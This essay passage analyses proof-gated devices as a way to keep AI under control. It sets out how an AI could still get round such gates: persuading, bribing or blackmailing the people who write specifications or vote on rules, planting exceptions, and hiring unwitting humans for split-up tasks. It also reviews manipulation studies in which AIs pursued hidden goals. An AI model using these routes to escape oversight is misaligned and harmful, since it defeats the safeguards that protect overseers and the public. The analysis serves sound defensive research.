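The most useful measurement would compare the number of ungated devices with the number an attacker needs. Experts could estimate how many synthesisers of a given type it would take to make a dangerous quantity of a virus. For chips, they could measure how much computing power an AI needs to do particular kinds of harm, and repeat the measurement as software improves. If there are more ungated devices than an attacker needs, strengthening the gates wastes money until coverage improves.

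Nobody can count hidden devices directly, but inspectors can check whether devices they find in other ways, such as through second-hand sales or customs seizures, are in a registry. If 190 out of 200 are, the registry probably covers about 95 per cent of the devices that turn up in those places. Its coverage of all devices could be lower, because devices that people are hiding would be less likely to turn up.

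Testers should also record how many gates each newly discovered flaw opens and how long owners take to repair those gates. The model with independent gates is a fair guide if most flaws affect a single device, but if they usually affect a whole product line, 10,000 gates may give little more protection than one.

To compare the two fairly, researchers would also have to estimate how often a purpose-built box fails under attack and how many AIs of similar ability are running without one. If no such AIs are running unboxed, a 1 per cent chance of escape is a good reason to use a box. If ten are, even a perfect box would leave those ten for the gates to stop.

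## Which people an AI could still persuade under proof gating

An AI can't persuade a proof checker, but it could still persuade the people who decide what the checker will check. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that an AI will probably be able to sway people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail. A small group with a lot of power would be a target, so they want no small group to be able to cause a catastrophe. Today, for example, military personnel follow classified manuals on when to launch a nuclear weapon.

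Gates would take people out of individual decisions. An AI that wants a forbidden DNA sequence gains nothing by persuading the technician who runs the synthesiser, because the technician cannot make the gate accept a false proof. The AI would have to persuade someone earlier in the process, and there are still quite a few such people.

### The people behind a gate

| Who | What a persuaded person could do | Main safeguards |
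|---|---|---|
| Writers of specifications | Add an exception that lets a harmful command through | Publish the rule so that outsiders can look for exceptions |
| Voters on rule changes | Approve a dangerous change, or block a necessary one | Require several approvals and a delay |
| Holders of signing keys | Sign an update that nobody voted for | Require several keys, with holders in different places |
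| Makers and inspectors of hardware | Build in a flaw, or pass a device that has one | Publish designs and have rival teams inspect samples |
| Governments and companies | Exempt a device, or never require gates at all | Public debate |

The checker does not protect against a corrupt specification. One commenter on Tegmark and Omohundro's paper asked what would stop somebody from specifying that a plane will fly into any building of their choice. An AI could prove that the plane's software obeys this rule, and the gate would enforce it. Publishing the specification helps because a single honest reader can expose a bad exception. A biosafety board might not want to publish a list of the most dangerous sequences, but it could safely publish a list of permitted ones.

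An emergency override would recreate the role of the gatekeeper in the AI-box games, because if a duty engineer can switch a gate off alone, the AI only has to persuade that engineer.

The decision to adopt gates has no technical safeguard. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that no amount of technical work will be enough if the first company to build a superintelligence can capture its national government. Experiments on AI persuasion are more relevant to this decision than they were to gatekeepers, because in most of them the AI tried to change people's opinions about public policy. An AI would only have to convince legislators that gates cost too much, which would be true for some devices. The argument from persuasion therefore applies to this decision with almost full force.

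### How several approvals can fail

Suppose that a biosafety board has seven members, that five must approve a new sequence, and that an AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of winning over each member. The chance that it wins over at least five is

21 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 7 × 0.1<sup>6</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.00018,

or about one in 5,700. If any two members of a five-person board could approve a sequence, the chance would be about 8 per cent, hardly better than relying on one person.

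The seven-person board has a weakness too, because three members can block any change. The AI has a 2.6 per cent chance of persuading at least three, which makes it almost 150 times as likely to block a vote as to win one. That could be disastrous if the board were voting to remove a sequence that had turned out to be dangerous. Removing a sequence should therefore take fewer votes than adding one.

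Cryptocurrency companies already use multi-person approval, and smart contracts enforce it much as a gate would. In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit without breaking the rule that several people had to sign. NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the thieves altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions. The page worked normally until Bybit was about to move money out of its main store, then showed a routine transfer while the signers were actually approving the handover of the whole store. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers did not check the full details on their separate signing devices. Their errors were far from independent, because they all trusted the same false display.

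In April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from another exchange, Drift, which let any two of its five security council members approve a change. BlockSec (2026), a security company, reports that the attacker used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign harmful transactions in advance. Approvals on that blockchain normally expire after about 90 seconds, but the attacker used a feature that kept these valid indefinitely. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million* (2026) reports that the transactions ran weeks after the approvals. Blockaid's *285M Gone* adds that the council's rule did not require a delay between approval and execution.

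No one has reported that any of these signers wanted to give the money away. Neither theft would have counted as a win in the AI-box games, because Yudkowsky's protocol requires the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A real AI could also escape by tricking someone, so the games may understate the danger from deception.

The attackers were human, and a superintelligence would presumably do better. But the weaknesses they used would be fairly easy to fix. Each signer could read the request on a separate device from a different manufacturer, and approvals could expire quickly. A meta-contract could also impose a delay of, say, a month before any new permission took effect, so that outsiders could object and a persuaded member could reconsider. The AI could not talk the board into waiving the delay if the board had no power to waive it.

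Bribery and blackmail call for a different precaution, hiding which members signed, so that the AI cannot check whether a bribed or blackmailed member complied. This also prevents honest investigators from seeing who signed.

### From one gatekeeper to a committee

Yudkowsky's protocol uses a single gatekeeper, gives him sole authority to release the AI, and forbids him to consult friends. These three conditions were among those that most helped the AI player, and a gate whose rules only a board can change removes all of them.

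But gating also removes some conditions that helped the gatekeeper. The AI player could not offer real money or make real threats, and he could talk only to someone who had agreed to play and knew what he wanted. An AI outside a box needs to win over more people than a boxed AI does, but it can pay or threaten them, choose which board member to approach, and pretend to be a colleague.

Forum users have argued about whether a committee would resist persuasion better than one person. Some say a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince, particularly if it replaces anyone who shows signs of wavering. Others reply that every extra member is another target, and that the AI could start with the weakest and use that person to pressure the rest.

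One of the variants that Yudkowsky listed in 2002 would test this directly. The committee has the right to free the AI only when its members act together, but the AI can talk secretly with any of them. That member may then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or falsely. A later forum proposal, *The AI Box Box*, separates the conversation from the decision. The person who talks to the AI cannot release it or anything it says, and can only make a brief statement to a committee, which must agree unanimously to pass the statement on. (The proposal also involves drugging everyone to impair their memories, which a biosafety board could presumably skip.)

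There is better evidence about the ban on advice. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions while talking to an AI, which had a hidden goal in half the conversations. With a hidden goal, the AI got the decision it wanted 65.4 per cent of the time. When a second AI read the conversation and privately warned the person about manipulation, the figure fell to 30.4 per cent. In the scenario most like opening a box, the first AI sought access to all the files in the user's home directory, and the warnings cut its success by 39 percentage points.

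The adviser was a weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging for supervising a superintelligence with a less capable system. But the gap between these two models was small compared with the gap between a superintelligence and its supervisor, and the manipulator still succeeded in almost a third of cases. The warnings also made people somewhat too suspicious of honest AIs, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. A biosafety board could probably tolerate that much extra caution.

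Giving each board member several AI advisers might make the member easier to persuade. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which 348 people received advice from panels of one, three or five AIs. People relied too heavily on panels that agreed, but a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. A board should therefore choose advisers that are likely to disagree with one another, probably by buying them from different companies.

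AIs that join the discussion as members can also change what a group agrees on. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, asked mixed groups to describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. When one participant in eight was an AI, the group agreed more than an all-human group did, and mostly on the humans' ideas. When three quarters were AIs, the group also agreed strongly, but all the ideas in the final descriptions came from the AIs. The humans at first resisted wording they thought came from an AI, then gradually accepted it. Describing a shape is very different from approving a pathogen, and the participants had no reason to hold out. Still, a board that lets AIs into its meetings should keep them a small minority.

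People can also become harder to persuade with experience. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people complied less over repeated interactions once they had found the AI unreliable. A superintelligence would try to avoid this by staying reliable until the vote it wanted to influence.

### When an AI drafts the specification

An AI that writes the specification may not need to persuade anybody. The commenter who worried about the plane also imagined one AI turning "no-one can fly this plane into a building" into a formal specification. A second AI then writes the plane's software, with a proof that it obeys the specification, and the checker approves the proof. People don't have to trust the second AI, but they still have to trust the first, because the checker doesn't check whether the specification means what they wanted.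 The commenter asked where anyone would get an AI safe enough to write the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro would keep humans in control of specifications, and Omohundro pointed out in the same discussion that coarse rules are often simple and usable on many devices. This reply works well for a drone's height limit, which anyone can read, but less well for a laboratory manual that grows to a thousand pages of formal rules, where a tired reviewer could easily miss one planted exception.

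People could avoid relying on such a reviewer by demanding proofs about the specification itself. They might ask for a proof that no sequence on a list of known pathogens satisfies the new rule, or that the rule never lets fewer than five members approve a change. A meta-contract could require these proofs before the rule took effect. People would then need to read only a page or two of short statements carefully, no matter who had written the other thousand pages. They would be protected only from the exceptions they had thought to rule out, but that is much better than trusting the AI's word.

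### People as actuators

An AI can also avoid the gates by asking people to do things by hand. People can carry out commands physically, as motors do, but nobody asks them for a proof first, and they don't need to know what they are helping with.

A website called RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks publicly listed on one day that month. Software had posted 99 of them, though a person may have been directing it. The median pay was $25 per worker. Workers saw a description of the task but not its purpose, and had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was human. Some tasks involved impersonating somebody or getting past a login check, and an AI might use such help against a board member.

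AIs hiring people is so far more a possibility than an established practice. Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, cites an analysis of 779 offers which found that people had posted about 87 per cent of them. One worker earned $70 for holding a sign in Budapest that said an AI had hired him, but the job was an artist's idea. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, calls RentAHuman's success symbolic for now. Plenty of people are willing to do the work, however. The site advertises more than 787,000 profiles, and an AI could also recruit people by email or through ordinary freelance sites.

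Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with only one false alarm. Such rules catch tasks whose descriptions look suspicious. If an AI hired one person to collect a package, another to rent a garage and a third to leave a box at a station, no single description would look suspicious. The 100,000 car chargers pose the same problem, but people, unlike devices, have no gate on which to enforce a joint rule.

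How much an AI can weaken gates by persuading people depends on whether people can do the machine's work themselves. A cyclist can deliver a parcel that a gated drone won't carry, and someone with a spanner can open a pipe whose valve has a gate. Fraud, arson and most sabotage don't require a gated machine. At the other extreme, if everyone on Earth did one sum a second, they would need about 400 million years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so no hired workforce can replace a data centre. DNA synthesis lies in between, because skilled people can join short pieces by hand. Gates are therefore most useful on AI chips and on synthesisers that make long sequences, and least useful on machines that only save people effort.

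### Committee games with published results

Researchers could measure how well boards resist persuasion by playing the box game with committees. An AI model would try to get a harmless item labelled as forbidden onto a board's approved list. Some games would have a single gatekeeper, and others a board of seven that needs five votes to approve an item. The researchers would also vary whether the AI could contact members secretly, whether members had an adviser, and whether approval took effect only after a week. Members would lose real money if the forbidden item got through. The AI could use tricks as well as arguments, and some requests should be honest, since otherwise a board could win by refusing everything.

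The organisers should announce every game in advance and publish every log, including those of dull games that the AI lost. They could also let outsiders question the gatekeeper publicly before the game, a suggestion Yudkowsky recorded from a reader, Hal Finney. People would then know how firmly the gatekeeper had meant to refuse.

The most informative comparison would be between boards and single gatekeepers. If single gatekeepers gave in 30 per cent of the time and board members decided independently, boards would give in about 3 per cent of the time. A rate of 15 per cent would suggest that persuaded members were winning over the others or that one trick was fooling several members, and the organisers could use the logs to tell which. If no board gave in during 300 games, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 1 per cent for that AI and those conditions.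 Repeating the games with each new model would show whether boards were losing more often as AI improved.
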